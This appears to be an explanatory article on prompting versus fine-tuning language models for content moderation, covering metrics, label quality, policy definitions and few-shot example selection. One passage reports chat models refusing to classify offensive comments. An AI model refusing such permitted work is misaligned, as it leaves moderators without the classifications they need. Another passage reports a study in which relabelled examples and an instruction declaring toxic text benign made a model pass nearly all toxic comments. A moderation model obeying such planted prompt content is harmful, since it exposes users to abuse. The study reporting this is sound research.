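# Fine-tuning and prompting language models for content moderation: when training on labelled harmful text helps

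## Moderation as a classification task

Content moderation means finding posts, comments and messages that break a platform's rules and deciding what to do about them. Large platforms receive more text than people can read, so software makes many of these decisions or sorts the material for human reviewers. The rules are long and full of exceptions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted about 3,000 words in the social network Bluesky's moderation policy and about 26,000 in Meta's.

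A language model can apply such rules in two basic ways. Someone can write the rules into a prompt, the text sent to the model with the comment, and ask whether the comment breaks them. Or engineers can train the model further on comments that people have already labelled as violations or as permitted. A prompt is quick to write and change, whereas labels take time and money to produce, so the practical question is when training is worth it.

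### The task

A compact definition comes from a group at Meta, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. Let P be a written policy and C a piece of content. The system estimates the probability that C violates P, and the platform acts if that probability reaches a threshold τ:

flag C if p(violation | P, C) ≥ τ

The platform may act on a comment by deleting it, hiding it behind a warning or sending it to a reviewer. Engineers choose the threshold τ using a validation set, which is labelled text kept out of training. Lowering τ catches more violations but also more acceptable comments, so a platform that deletes automatically will usually want a higher τ than one that only sends comments to reviewers.

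Some platforms also need to know which rule a comment broke. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, treat this as a choice among "no rules broken" and each applicable rule. They distinguish it from harmful-content detection, where the system has to reproduce a label such as "offensive" without receiving a policy. Much of the research on automated moderation studies harmful-content detection. There, the annotators' instructions serve as the policy, but the classifier never receives them.

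### One comment, four routes

In an invented example, a neighbourhood forum has the rule "Do not demean people for their nationality, ethnicity or religion; criticism of governments is allowed." A user writes, "Three new families from across the border on our street. Better count the bicycles." The comment contains no slur or open accusation, but most readers will take it to mean that foreigners steal. Reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether it breaks the rule.

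In zero-shot prompting, the forum asks a model to classify the comment from instructions alone. This is usually a generative model, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, such as GPT or Qwen. The prompt contains the rule, the comment and a yes-or-no question. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software can use either the answer or the probability of "yes". Whether the model flags the bicycle comment depends on its original training and the wording of the rule. In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) built 95 moderators this way, giving GPT-3.5 the description and numbered rules of a different Reddit community for each.

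Few-shot prompting adds a handful of labelled examples to the prompt. The forum might include an old comment about "lazy" foreigners, marked as a violation, and a complaint about a neighbouring government, marked as permitted. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change. The examples affect only the model's response to that prompt, so the next prompt must include them again. Majumdar and colleagues supplied ten posts for each label, while Mazzoni and Failla used software to find the five earlier cases most similar to the post under review.

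Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model's weights on texts paired with the correct labels. The forum could apply it to an encoder model, a smaller model such as BERT or DeBERTa that turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers) and usually ends in a layer that outputs a score for each class. For each labelled comment, the training program computes a loss that grows as the probability of the correct label falls, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Afterwards the encoder scores the bicycle comment without the rule in its input, so the rule affects the score only through the labels used in training. The score will probably be high if reviewers removed many similar insinuations, but it may well be low if the training set contains only open slurs.

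Engineers can fine-tune a generative model in the same way. The input is a prompt, the target is the correct answer, and training raises the probability of that answer. Many teams use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The prompt can still include the moderation rule, so that both the rule's wording and the labelled examples affect the model's decision.

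| Route | What the forum supplies | What changes in the model | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | Policy text | Nothing | A generative model processes policy and comment every time |
| Few-shot prompt | Policy text and a handful of labelled examples | Nothing | The same, with a longer prompt |
| Fine-tuned encoder model | Labelled comments, from about a hundred to tens of thousands | The encoder's weights and its output layer | A training run, then a small model that processes the comment alone |
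| Fine-tuned generative model | Labelled comments, often with the policy text | All the weights, or small added matrices | A heavier training run, then a larger model for every comment |

Two newer kinds of system make this comparison less simple. The first is the decision model, which returns probabilities over options supplied by the user and writes no text. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) compares trained classifiers with Jev, a commercial decision model on the market since September 2026. The forum can use Jev without labels of its own, so it belongs on the prompting side of the comparison. The second is the policy-following model, which its maker trains once to apply whatever written policy a user later supplies.

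### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose the forum tests a classifier on 1,000 comments, of which reviewers judged 100 to be violations. The outcome depends on the threshold:

| Threshold | Violations flagged | Violations missed | Permitted comments flagged | Permitted comments left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 860 |
| 0.8 | 45 | 55 | 5 | 895 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that are true violations, which at the lower threshold is 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of violations that the classifier flags, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is 0.73 here. A harmonic mean stays near the smaller number, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 score by flagging only the most obvious violations. On a random sample of posts, many with images, Majumdar and colleagues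 measured a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12 for Bluesky's own moderation service. The ordinary average of the two is 0.56, but the F1 score was 0.22.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide when violations are scarce. The classifier in the table reaches 94% at the lower threshold, but a program that flags nothing would reach 90%. Macro-F1 corrects for this by computing F1 for each class and averaging the scores with equal weight. The classifier scores 0.97 on the permitted class and 0.73 on the violating class, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.85. The program that flags nothing gets 0.47. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) chose macro-F1 in *To Jev or Not?* because the share of hateful texts in their four test sets ranged from 24% to 69%.

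At the higher threshold, 45 of the 50 flagged items are true violations, so precision is 90%, and recall has fallen to 45%. This 45% is the classifier's recall at 90% precision, the share of all violations it catches when the threshold is set to give that precision. Liu and colleagues use this metric for Meta's tasks. It suits a platform that removes content automatically and can tolerate about one wrong removal in ten.

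Other measures cover all thresholds at once. The ROC curve plots recall against the share of permitted comments that the classifier wrongly flags. The area under it, AUROC, equals the chance that a random violation receives a higher score than a random permitted comment. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every violation scores above every permitted comment. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

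Precision depends on the base rate, the share of content that violates the policy, and test sets often have an artificial base rate. Kumar and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on equal numbers of removed and unremoved comments and found a median precision of 83% and a median recall of 40%. With the same error rates, precision would be lower in ordinary traffic, where violations are rare.

### Where the labels come from

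All of these measures assume that the labels are correct. Past removals are the easiest labels to get because moderators have already made them. Kumar and colleagues drew 500 removed and 500 unremoved comments from each Reddit community. But an unremoved comment is weak evidence that moderators found it acceptable, since they may never have read it. Majumdar and colleagues reviewed Bluesky posts by hand under the platform's policy. They judged 83.7% of the posts that Bluesky had labelled to be unsafe, along with 34.6% of the unlabelled posts that they had picked for their resemblance to labelled ones. A model trained on Bluesky's labels would learn to treat the unsafe posts that Bluesky missed as safe. Moderators also contradict each other. *The Gray Area* (2026), a study of Reddit moderation logs, examines cases in which several moderators took different actions on the same item.

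Crowd workers, paid by the task, supply labels in bulk. In *RP-Mod & RP-Crowd*, Assenmacher, Niemann and colleagues (2021) collected five crowd votes on each of 85,000 comments from a German newspaper, whose own moderators had blocked 7,141 of them. All five workers rejected only 419. Agreement among the workers was 0.19 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A BERT encoder fine-tuned on the crowd's majority verdicts reached an AUROC of 0.914, against 0.791 for the best model fine-tuned on the moderators' decisions. The two figures come from differently sampled test sets, so the gap is only indicative. Assenmacher and colleagues suggest that the moderators' decisions may have been harder to predict because moderators knew which accounts to watch, which a classifier cannot learn from the text of a comment.

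Expert labels are slow to produce. According to Liu and colleagues, policy writers at Meta first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Going from a few hundred labels to a few thousand good ones usually takes several months. Experts also don't always agree. In *PerspectiveMod*, Vecchi, Falk and colleagues (2025) asked five experienced moderators and a larger group of crowd workers whether 225 comments needed moderation. The experts generally said yes to fewer than 30% of the comments, while some crowd workers said yes to as many as 90%, and agreement was close to chance even among the experts. The question was unusually open, since moderation included helping a discussion along as well as policing it. The two reviewers who first labelled the Bluesky posts worked from a written policy and reached an agreement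 of 0.813 on a comparable scale.

That contrast fits a distinction in *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), a survey of 135 hate-speech datasets. Under prescriptive guidelines, annotators apply one given reading of the rule, while under descriptive guidelines they use their own judgement. Of the datasets surveyed, 23 reported no definition of hate speech. In 48, a simple majority vote settled disagreements, and in nine the creators discarded the disputed items. A dataset without disputed items would probably not contain the bicycle comment, so a classifier's score on that dataset would be little evidence of how it handles such cases.

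Definitions differ too, even among careful datasets. One of the four datasets that Paschalides and colleagues used excludes from its definition of hate attacks on people solely for being male, white or heterosexual. Another includes hostility based on any innate characteristic, so a sentence expressing contempt for all men is hateful only under the second definition. Researchers can also treat the same label in opposite ways. HateXplain sorts posts into hateful, offensive and normal. Paschalides and colleagues merged "offensive" with "normal" as non-hate, whereas Mazzoni and Failla left out the hateful posts and used "offensive" as the harmful class.

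This biases comparisons between training and prompting. A fine-tuned model learns the annotators' habits along with the rule, while a zero-shot model is given only the rule's wording. Where the two differ, a test against the annotators' labels favours the fine-tuned model, even if the zero-shot model's verdict fits the policy better. That advantage is real if the platform wants to reproduce the annotators' habits, but it is an artefact of the test if those habits are mistakes.

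### Users' posts and chatbot traffic

Moderating users' posts means deciding whether a post breaks a community's rules. Since the arrival of chatbots, developers also screen what users type into a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back. They typically check whether a request seeks something harmful, or whether a response provides it. Some developers train special classifiers, known as guard models, for this purpose. WildGuard, a guard model described in *ExpGuard* (2026), uses a corpus of 48,783 prompts and 37,976 prompt-response pairs in 13 risk categories. Other teams prompt general models instead, and *BELLS-O* (2026) tests several of these on 1,400 chatbot inputs.

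The two fields share tools. *TWGuard* (2026) lists commercial services, such as Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety, that handle both user-written and AI-generated content. But the problems differ. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that older moderation classifiers were not built for the long exchanges typical of chatbots. Guard models, in turn, can do badly on ordinary posts. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the guard model Llama Guard 4 the full Bluesky policy, it had an F1 score of 0.24 on random posts, while a general model from the same family scored 0.44 with the same policy. Studies of both kinds of screening bear on the choice between training and prompting, but a method that improves one may not improve the other.

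### When does training beat a good prompt?

Training should be compared with a good prompt, because a careless one makes training look better than it is. In *BELLS-O*, replacing a one-line prompt with a longer one raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 10 percentage points, but two of the four models tested did best with the short prompt. Whether training beats a well-chosen prompt depends on the task, the number of labels and how long the labels stay valid.

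The benefit of fine-tuning varies widely by task. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026) reports that fine-tuning beat prompting for every model on four kinds of harmful German tweets. The largest model, with 128 billion parameters, gained between 7 and 36 F1 points. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) compares a model of 4 billion parameters before and after training on a collection of hate-speech datasets. Its score rose from 20.2 to 51.8 for sorting sexist posts into fine-grained types, but fell from 58.1 to 56.8 on a test of hatred against immigrants and women.

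The crossover point is the number of labels at which a trained classifier becomes more accurate than a given prompted model. Iqbal and colleagues put it at 100 to 250 labels for a DeBERTa encoder compared with Jev on hate speech. On CLINC150, a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, unrelated to moderation, the encoder never became clearly more accurate than Jev, even with the full training set.

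A prompted model is quicker to update when a platform changes its rules. If the forum decides next month to permit sarcasm about newcomers, it can edit its prompt in a minute, but the fine-tuned encoder will keep applying the old standard until someone relabels comments and retrains it. However, *CHAIRO* (2026) notes that when criteria are ambiguous, small changes in wording can alter a prompted model's decisions, so an edit meant for sarcasm may also change decisions the forum wanted to keep.

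## Prompting with a written policy

In zero-shot prompting, anything the platform wants the model to know about its rules has to be in the prompt. The neighbourhood forum might write one in four parts:

| Part | The forum's text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Role | "You moderate comments on a neighbourhood forum." | Sets the task and the setting |
| Policy | "Do not demean people for their nationality, ethnicity or religion; criticism of governments is allowed." | Defines a violation |
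| Content | The comment in quotation marks, perhaps with the post it answers | Supplies the text to classify |
| Answer format | "Answer Yes if the comment breaks the rule and No if it does not." | Lets software read the result |

The Reddit prompt that Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 has the same parts. They had the model answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that software can read. The fields hold a yes-or-no decision, the text and numbers of any broken rules, a severity rating from 1 to 5, and an explanation. The model writes its answer in order, so the explanation, which comes last, cannot have influenced the decision.

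Software that reads the probability of "yes", and not just the generated word, starts from the logits, the raw scores that the model computes for every candidate token. If z_yes and z_no are the logits of the two permitted answers, then

p(violation) = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

Logits of 2 for "yes" and 1 for "no" give "yes" a probability of 0.73, which the platform can compare with its threshold τ. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, produces its scores this way. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) counts a text as a violation when the score is above 0.5.

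If token probabilities are not available, a platform can ask the model for a numerical rating. In a separate test on toxic comments, Kumar and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each comment from 1 to 10. Moving the cut-off from 5 to 10 raised precision from 0.71 to 0.94 but lowered recall from 0.78 to 0.25.

### What the definition changes

The policy in a prompt can be one sentence or thousands of words. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, tested how much the policy's content matters. They collected 20 definitions of hate speech from research papers, platform rules, official documents and chatbots, and broke them into 14 elements. They then combined these elements into new definitions, keeping each element's wording fixed.

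The basic definition of hate speech covers content that conveys malevolent intentions toward a group or an individual because of characteristics attributed to the group. Longer versions add a list of such characteristics, a sentence about the consequences of hate speech, an exception for attacks on someone's personality or opinions, or a note that hate speech can be implicit.

They gave these definitions to three fairly small open models and measured macro-F1 on 3,901 texts from each of three datasets. HateCheck contains synthetic test sentences, Learning from the Worst contains difficult examples that people wrote with a model in the loop, and Measuring Hate Speech contains real social media posts.

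| Model | Dataset | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best definition tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | HateCheck | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | Learning from the Worst | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3 8B | Measuring Hate Speech | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Mistral 7B | HateCheck | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Mistral 7B | Learning from the Worst | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | Measuring Hate Speech | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
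| Flan-T5 XL | HateCheck | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Flan-T5 XL | Learning from the Worst | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Flan-T5 XL | Measuring Hate Speech | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

The best definition scored higher than no definition in six of the nine rows. The last column overstates how much a definition would help a platform, though, because it shows whichever definition scored highest in the test, and a platform has to choose its wording beforehand. The dataset's own definition, which should fit the labels best, beat no definition in only four rows. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 had already seen HateCheck in training, which would explain why it scored so well on it without a definition.

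Adding a definition to the prompt also changed the kinds of errors the models made. Llama-3 missed less hate speech but flagged more innocent text, while Mistral flagged less innocent text. Single sentences aimed at a known problem had clearer effects. For example, the exception for attacks on personality or opinions cut Mistral's error rate on misleading but non-hateful sentences from 34.8% to 23.3%. A moderator who sees the same mistake recur therefore has some reason to add a clause about it, but should check what else the clause changes.

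For vaguer categories, leaving out the definition can greatly reduce recall. When Kumar and colleagues removed the definition of toxicity from a GPT-3.5 prompt, recall fell from 0.84 to 0.13, while precision rose from 0.69 to 0.85. Without the definition, the model rated only a small share of the comments that human raters found toxic high enough to count as toxic.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

The 2023 Reddit experiment was an early large test of prompting with community rules. GPT-3.5 had a median precision of 83% but a median accuracy of only 64%, because it missed most of the comments that moderators had removed. These misses made up 87% of its errors.

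Results varied greatly by community. In r/movies, GPT-3.5 caught 68% of removed comments with 95% precision. In r/askscience, where experts answer questions and moderation often requires outside knowledge, it caught 11%. GPT-3.5 also used some kinds of rule more readily than others, citing 87% of the rules that forbid something at least once, compared with 71% of the rules about format.

This task is still hard for newer models. *PluRule* (2026) is a benchmark of 13,371 rule violations from 1,989 Reddit communities. It covers nine languages and includes some images. Each violation is paired with a comment from the same discussion that complies with the rule, and the model must either name the exact rule broken or answer that none was. A program that always answers "no rules broken" gets 50%. GPT-5.2, with high reasoning effort, got 55.0% from the comment alone and 57.7% with the most helpful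 surrounding context. In Mazzoni and Failla's breakdown of the 55.0% figure, GPT-5.2 named the right rule for 41% of violations and wrongly flagged 31% of the compliant comments. Rules that most communities share, such as those on civility and self-promotion, were easier.

These scores are not directly comparable with those of 2023, because naming the rule is harder than deciding whether to remove a comment. *The Gray Area* used a set-up closer to the older one. It gave six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash, a community's name, description and rules, and asked whether to approve or remove a comment. The best model, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 of 0.61 on cases that human moderators had not disputed. On cases where moderators had contradicted one another, it had 0.51, about what guessing would give on this balanced sample. GPT-3.5's median precision and recall in 2023 correspond to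 a macro-F1 of about 0.63. The communities differ, and the newer sample leans towards political ones, but the scores show no sign of a large advance.

Models do better when asked whether a text is harmful in a widely shared sense. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) report in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* that GPT-5.2 agreed with the labels of four general moderation datasets in 76% to 91% of cases. Models seem to struggle largely with local rules and their local interpretation.

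Reddit is nevertheless building this approach into its optional Rules Hub, which uses language models to judge whether a post matches the intent of a community's rule. Android Authority (2026) reports tests in more than 700 communities. Moderators choose whether the system removes suspected violations or flags them for review. Review looks like the safer setting for most rules, given the error rates on *PluRule*.

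### Wording, refusals and unusable answers

Some models are more sensitive to a prompt's wording than others. *The Gray Area* tested 11 templates on its four open models, varying the role, the answer format and whether the model had to justify its decision. The standard deviation of macro-F1 across templates was about 0.073 for Qwen 7B and 0.032 for Qwen 32B, so the larger model was less sensitive. For Qwen 7B, the choice of template mattered more than most of the changes of definition in the study by Melis and colleagues.

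Kumar and colleagues found that adding Reddit's general etiquette guide to the prompt, or asking GPT-3.5 to think step by step, changed its F1 by no more than 0.02 in the three communities they tested. Two prompts with the same F1 can still lead to different decisions on individual comments, which are what users notice.

A model can also refuse to classify an offensive comment, because developers train chat models to avoid producing offensive material. Mistral refused so often in the experiments of Melis and colleagues that they turned to structured generation, in which software blocks every token that does not fit the permitted format. The model then has to choose one of the labels, though it may choose the wrong one. Without structured generation, the platform needs a rule for refusals. Treating them as "no violation" would be risky, since the comments that provoke them may be the most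 abusive.

Other answers are malformed. In *The Gray Area*, some responses recommended both approval and removal, and others contained no decision that software could extract. Templates that asked for JSON gave the largest share of usable answers and, for three of the four open models, the highest macro-F1. A researcher can leave unusable answers out of the score, but a platform still has to handle those comments, so it should count unusable answers as a drawback of the prompt.

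### The model's own idea of harm

A model may give a readable answer but apply the wrong standard. Training gives it a general notion of what is harmful, which can outweigh the rule in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by giving models the same text under different criteria. One criterion concerned the author's harmful intent, and another covered only usable help, such as a method or a set of steps. The question "how do I kill a person and get away with it?" violates only the first, because it contains no instructions, but Llama 3.1 70B flagged it under both.

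The two criteria called for different answers on many texts. GPT-5.2 got both answers right for at most 53% of these texts on any dataset. On ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, it got both right for 17%, although it matched 91% of that dataset's ordinary labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 7% to 47% across datasets. A model can evidently score well on a general benchmark without closely following the specific rule it is given.

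In this study, another model, GPT-4.1, scored six features of each text, and fixed formulas turned the scores into the labels used as correct answers. On a sample of 200 texts, the majority vote of five human annotators matched the labels for intent 84% of the time and those for usable help 98% of the time. Faulty labels therefore probably explain only a small part of the failures.

The model's general notion of harm matters most in cases the policy doesn't settle. One example is reclaimed slurs, which were meant to insult a group but which its members use to show pride or affection. ShieldGemma's hate-speech policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group, so it is unclear whether reclaimed use is allowed. Chance and Chang ran eight language models on 300 posts labelled by members of the communities concerned. The models' agreement with the majority label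 ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Chance and Chang then added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The F1 score for recognising reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of use, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. They attribute the gain to this general drop rather than to better interpretation of the posts.

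Fuller definitions raised F1 for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but lowered it for Llama 3 and WildChat. The models' explanations borrowed words from the definitions whichever label the models chose, so an explanation that quotes the policy is weak evidence that the policy determined the label. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may follow such definitions better.

### Lines that the policy does not contain

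A prompt can fail even when the model understands both the comment and the rule. Suppose the neighbourhood forum has a thread for international football matches, and someone writes there of the visiting country's supporters, "They can't defend, and they can't cook either." The written rule forbids demeaning people for their nationality, so a careful reader could well flag the comment. But the moderators have left hundreds of such jokes in match threads for years, though they would remove the same sentence under a post welcoming a family from that country. The rule does not mention this distinction, and a model given only the comment cannot tell which thread it came from.

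Real communities have many such customs. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025), a study of Reddit moderation, notes that communities with similar rules, such as "Be civil", apply different criteria, which the stated rules rarely capture in full. Mazzoni and Failla provide indirect evidence from a dataset built on Facebook's 41 hate-speech rules. Jev chose the exact right outcome for 29% of sentences when given a compact version of the rules, and for 52% when also given five similar cases that had already been decided. The cases apparently added information about how to apply the rules that was missing from their wording.

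The forum could fix its prompt by stating the custom ("jokes about visiting teams and their supporters are allowed in match threads") and including the thread's title. The benefit of added context is uncertain. When Kumar and colleagues added the comment being answered to 4,131 replies that GPT-3.5 had misclassified, it corrected 35% of the errors, mostly comments wrongly flagged. They tested only errors, so the result does not show how many correct decisions the extra text would have made wrong. On *PluRule*, context raised GPT-5.2's score by less than three points.

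Some moderation decisions have no basis in the comment itself. Almost 40% of the comments in the logs behind *The Gray Area* were there because moderators had put the whole thread under review. Other decisions are mistakes. Two reviewers who examined GPT-3.5's errors in r/worldnews agreed with the model in 48% of the cases where it had flagged a comment that moderators left up, including a plain personal insult. Better wording in the prompt cannot help a model predict such oversights, and a platform should not want it to.

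### Fuller guidelines and automatic prompt search

Defenders of prompting can reply that many of these tests use prompts with little detail. Human annotators often work from long guidelines that cover borderline cases, whereas the definitions in the study by Melis and colleagues are a few sentences long, and a Reddit community's rules may be just as brief. A low score on such a test is therefore weak evidence of what a carefully written prompt could do.

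*Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (2025) tests eight models with a moderation policy in the prompt and introduces Guided-CoT, a prompt that leads the model through reasoning steps specific to antisemitism. Chance and Chang, reviewing earlier work on hate speech, note that combining a policy with this kind of domain-specific reasoning improved performance and reduced refusals. Any text added to a prompt has to settle cases that the shorter version left open. Length alone doesn't seem to be enough, since longer prompts had mixed results in *BELLS-O*.

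Software can also search for better wording by generating variants of a prompt, scoring each on labelled examples, then altering the best ones and repeating the process. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (2025) describes one such method and includes a hate-speech prompt for the ETHOS dataset. The prompt's "Knowledge" section lists signs of hate speech, such as negative generalisations about a group. Moderators can read a section like this and delete any line they disagree with, which they cannot do with a change to a model's weights.

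Searching for the best prompt requires labelled comments to score the candidates, even if the final prompt contains no examples. The chosen prompt may fit quirks of those comments, so it needs a test on fresh ones. If a platform already has a few hundred labelled comments, a fair comparison with fine-tuning would let the prompt's author use the same comments to find and fix the prompt's mistakes.

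## Adding labelled examples to the prompt

A platform with labelled comments can also turn to few-shot prompting. The prompt then holds the instructions t, k comments with their correct labels, and finally the new comment x. Software takes the label y to which the model gives the highest probability:

predicted label = the y that maximises P(y | t, (x₁, y₁), …, (x_k, y_k), x)

Labelled examples affect a model's output because language models learn in training to continue patterns. If the prompt contains eight comments, each followed by "Yes" or "No", the model will most likely follow a ninth with "Yes" or "No" too. Which answer it gives depends partly on how the ninth comment compares with the other eight.

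### What a few examples can convey

Examples in the prompt most easily show a model what form its answer should take. *AfriHate* (2025), a collection of hate-speech datasets in 15 African languages, reports that Mistral 7B's average macro-F1 was 13.1 without examples, 39.4 with five and 40.5 with ten. The texts fall into three classes, and random guessing would usually score well above 13. Without examples, the model was probably giving nearly every text the same label, or giving answers that software could not use. Five examples fixed most of that, and five more added little.

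Examples also suggest how common violations are and where the line between the classes lies. The neighbourhood forum's comment about "lazy" foreigners shows that an insult can break the rule without containing a slur. The written rule doesn't settle whether insinuation counts, but if the forum added the bicycle comment, marked as a violation, the model would have evidence that it does.

A few examples can't cover many exceptions or rare slang. Suppose that one in 500 of the forum's violations uses a new local nickname for the families from across the border. Eight violations picked at random would have less than a 2% chance of including the nickname, while a training set of 5,000 violations would contain it about ten times. Similarly, if the forum has thirty customs like the one about jokes in match threads, eight examples will leave most of them out.

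### Choosing the examples

The simplest method is to pick examples at random, often with equal numbers from each class, and use the same ones in every prompt. The alternative is retrieval, in which software searches a pool of labelled comments for those most similar to the comment under review, so that each comment gets its own examples. Some retrieval programs compare words, using formulas such as BM25, a standard search formula that gives a high score to texts that share words with the comment, especially rare words. Other programs turn each text into a vector and compare the vectors' directions, which can match texts that express the same idea in different words.

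Kim and Lee (2025), in *Selective Demonstration Retrieval for Improved Implicit Hate Speech Detection*, compared these methods on tweets whose hostility is mostly indirect. They kept the model (Qwen2.5 7B) and the dataset the same throughout:

| Examples in the prompt | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5 |
| Eight, random | 70.5 |
| Eight, retrieved by vector similarity | 72.3 |
| Eight, retrieved by shared words (BM25) | 73.8 |
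| Eight, retrieved by an adaptive method | 76.8 |

The adaptive method first has the model name the group the tweet is about, then looks for examples about the same group or a similar one. Differently labelled tweets about the same group should help the model distinguish hostility from a mere mention. But some of these examples have little else in common with the tweet. If their BM25 scores are low and the model's explanation relies on a quoted phrase of only one to three words, the software replaces them with the examples that share the most words with the tweet.

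Retrieval made the model less likely to flag tweets just for mentioning a vulnerable group, but the model still missed some implicit hostility. For the tweet "I have even less sympathy for refugees now", which the annotators had labelled as hate, the software found an example about refugees that also carried the hate label. The model still judged the tweet a personal opinion.

Retrieval needs a large pool of labelled examples, even though each prompt contains only a few. Kim and Lee drew their examples from the dataset's whole training set, so their eight-shot result does not show that eight labelled comments would be enough for a platform. Retrieval's advantage over training is that moderators can add a new decision to the pool and have it affect similar comments immediately.

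It is less clear whether the retrieved examples should be split equally between the two classes. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (Zhang, Zhang and Mi, 2025) tested five selection methods on three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, retrieval without balancing gave unstable results on spam and poor ones on toxic comments. In contrast, *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that unbalanced selection usually worked better for GPT-4o mini and Mistral 7B. Both results make sense. If moderators removed seven of the eight most similar past comments, that is evidence about the new one, and balancing discards some of it. But if the comments share only a swear word, seven "violation" labels will wrongly push the model towards that label.

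Similarity also matters less as the prompt grows. When Zhang, Zhang and Mi combined toxicity, spam and negative sentiment into a single "harmful" class, similar examples worked better than random ones in short prompts but worse in long ones. Llama's F1 was 0.918 with 192 random examples, compared with a best of 0.863 with balanced retrieval. The researchers suggest that variety becomes more useful than similarity when the prompt has room for many examples.

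### Order and label bias

The order of the examples can change a model's answer. Bonagiri and colleagues compared keeping the examples in the order the selection program picked them with putting the most similar example last, right before the text to classify. The GPT models did better with the most similar example last, but Mistral and Llama 2 did better with the program's original order. A platform that switches models should test the order again.

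A model may also favour the label that appears most often or most recently in the prompt. If six of the forum's eight examples are violations, or if the last three are, the model may label too many new posts as violations. Alternating the classes helps prevent this, and the forum can check for the problem by shuffling the examples and counting how many decisions change.

A few examples may also have little effect when they contradict a pattern that many others support. Zhang, Zhang and Mi simulated a user who doesn't mind toxic language by adding toxic comments labelled "benign" to the prompt. One or two of these made the model let toxic comments through when the prompt contained few other examples, but their effect weakened as the number of ordinary examples of spam and negative text grew. When the prompt contained eight relabelled comments and an instruction declaring toxic text benign,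 the model let through about 99% of toxic comments, even with 128 ordinary examples. So if the forum decides to allow sarcasm about newcomers, it should change the written rule as well as add an example.

### The cost of a longer prompt

The examples are part of the input every time the model classifies a comment. Suppose the forum's instructions take 150 tokens, each new comment takes 40 and each labelled example takes 45. The prompt grows from 190 tokens without examples to 550 with eight and 5,950 with 128, about 31 times the original length. If the examples never change, the software can often store the model's processing of them and reuse it. Retrieved examples differ from comment to comment, which prevents most of this reuse.

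Adding more examples often doesn't improve results enough to justify the longer prompt. Bonagiri and colleagues got 78.2% accuracy from GPT-4o mini with eight examples and 78.1% with fourteen. Zhang, Zhang and Mi raised F1 from 0.887 with 48 examples to 0.918 with 192, but used 48 in their later experiments because the shorter prompt was more efficient.

### Large gains

Bonagiri and colleagues had models classify YouTube videos as harmful or harmless by their titles. The harms ranged from hate and sexual content to gambling and clickbait. Without examples, four models reached 65% to 70% accuracy. GPT-4o mini reached 78.6% with twelve retrieved examples, and 80% with fourteen examples and the videos' thumbnails. Domain experts scored 91%, OpenAI's moderation service 56%, and Perspective, Google's service for scoring toxic language, 50%.

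These comparisons favour the prompted models in some ways. The models trailed experts by 11 points with images and 12 without, though the paper describes their performance as near that of experts. The correct answer for each video was the majority vote of crowd workers, experts and a GPT model, so the experts were scored partly against their own votes, and the GPT models may have scored higher because a related model also voted.

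The commercial services were a weak baseline. Half the videos were harmful, and Perspective had a recall of 98% and a precision of 50%, so it flagged almost everything. A higher threshold might have helped, though a toxicity score is a poor tool for finding clickbait. The experiment shows that examples improved the prompted models, but it gives little evidence of how well the two services handle the abusive comments they were built for.

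*Beyond Fine-Tuning* (Zubair, Asif and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain in Roman Urdu, which is Urdu written in Latin letters without standard spelling. When GPT-3.5 was given five toxic and five non-toxic comments as examples, its F1 rose from 0.670 to 0.857 and its accuracy from 72% to 91%. The published averages imply that without examples, GPT-3.5 caught nearly all the toxic comments but also flagged about a third of the non-toxic ones. With examples, it flagged fewer than a tenth of the non-toxic ones. The examples apparently showed it how much rough language the annotators had accepted.

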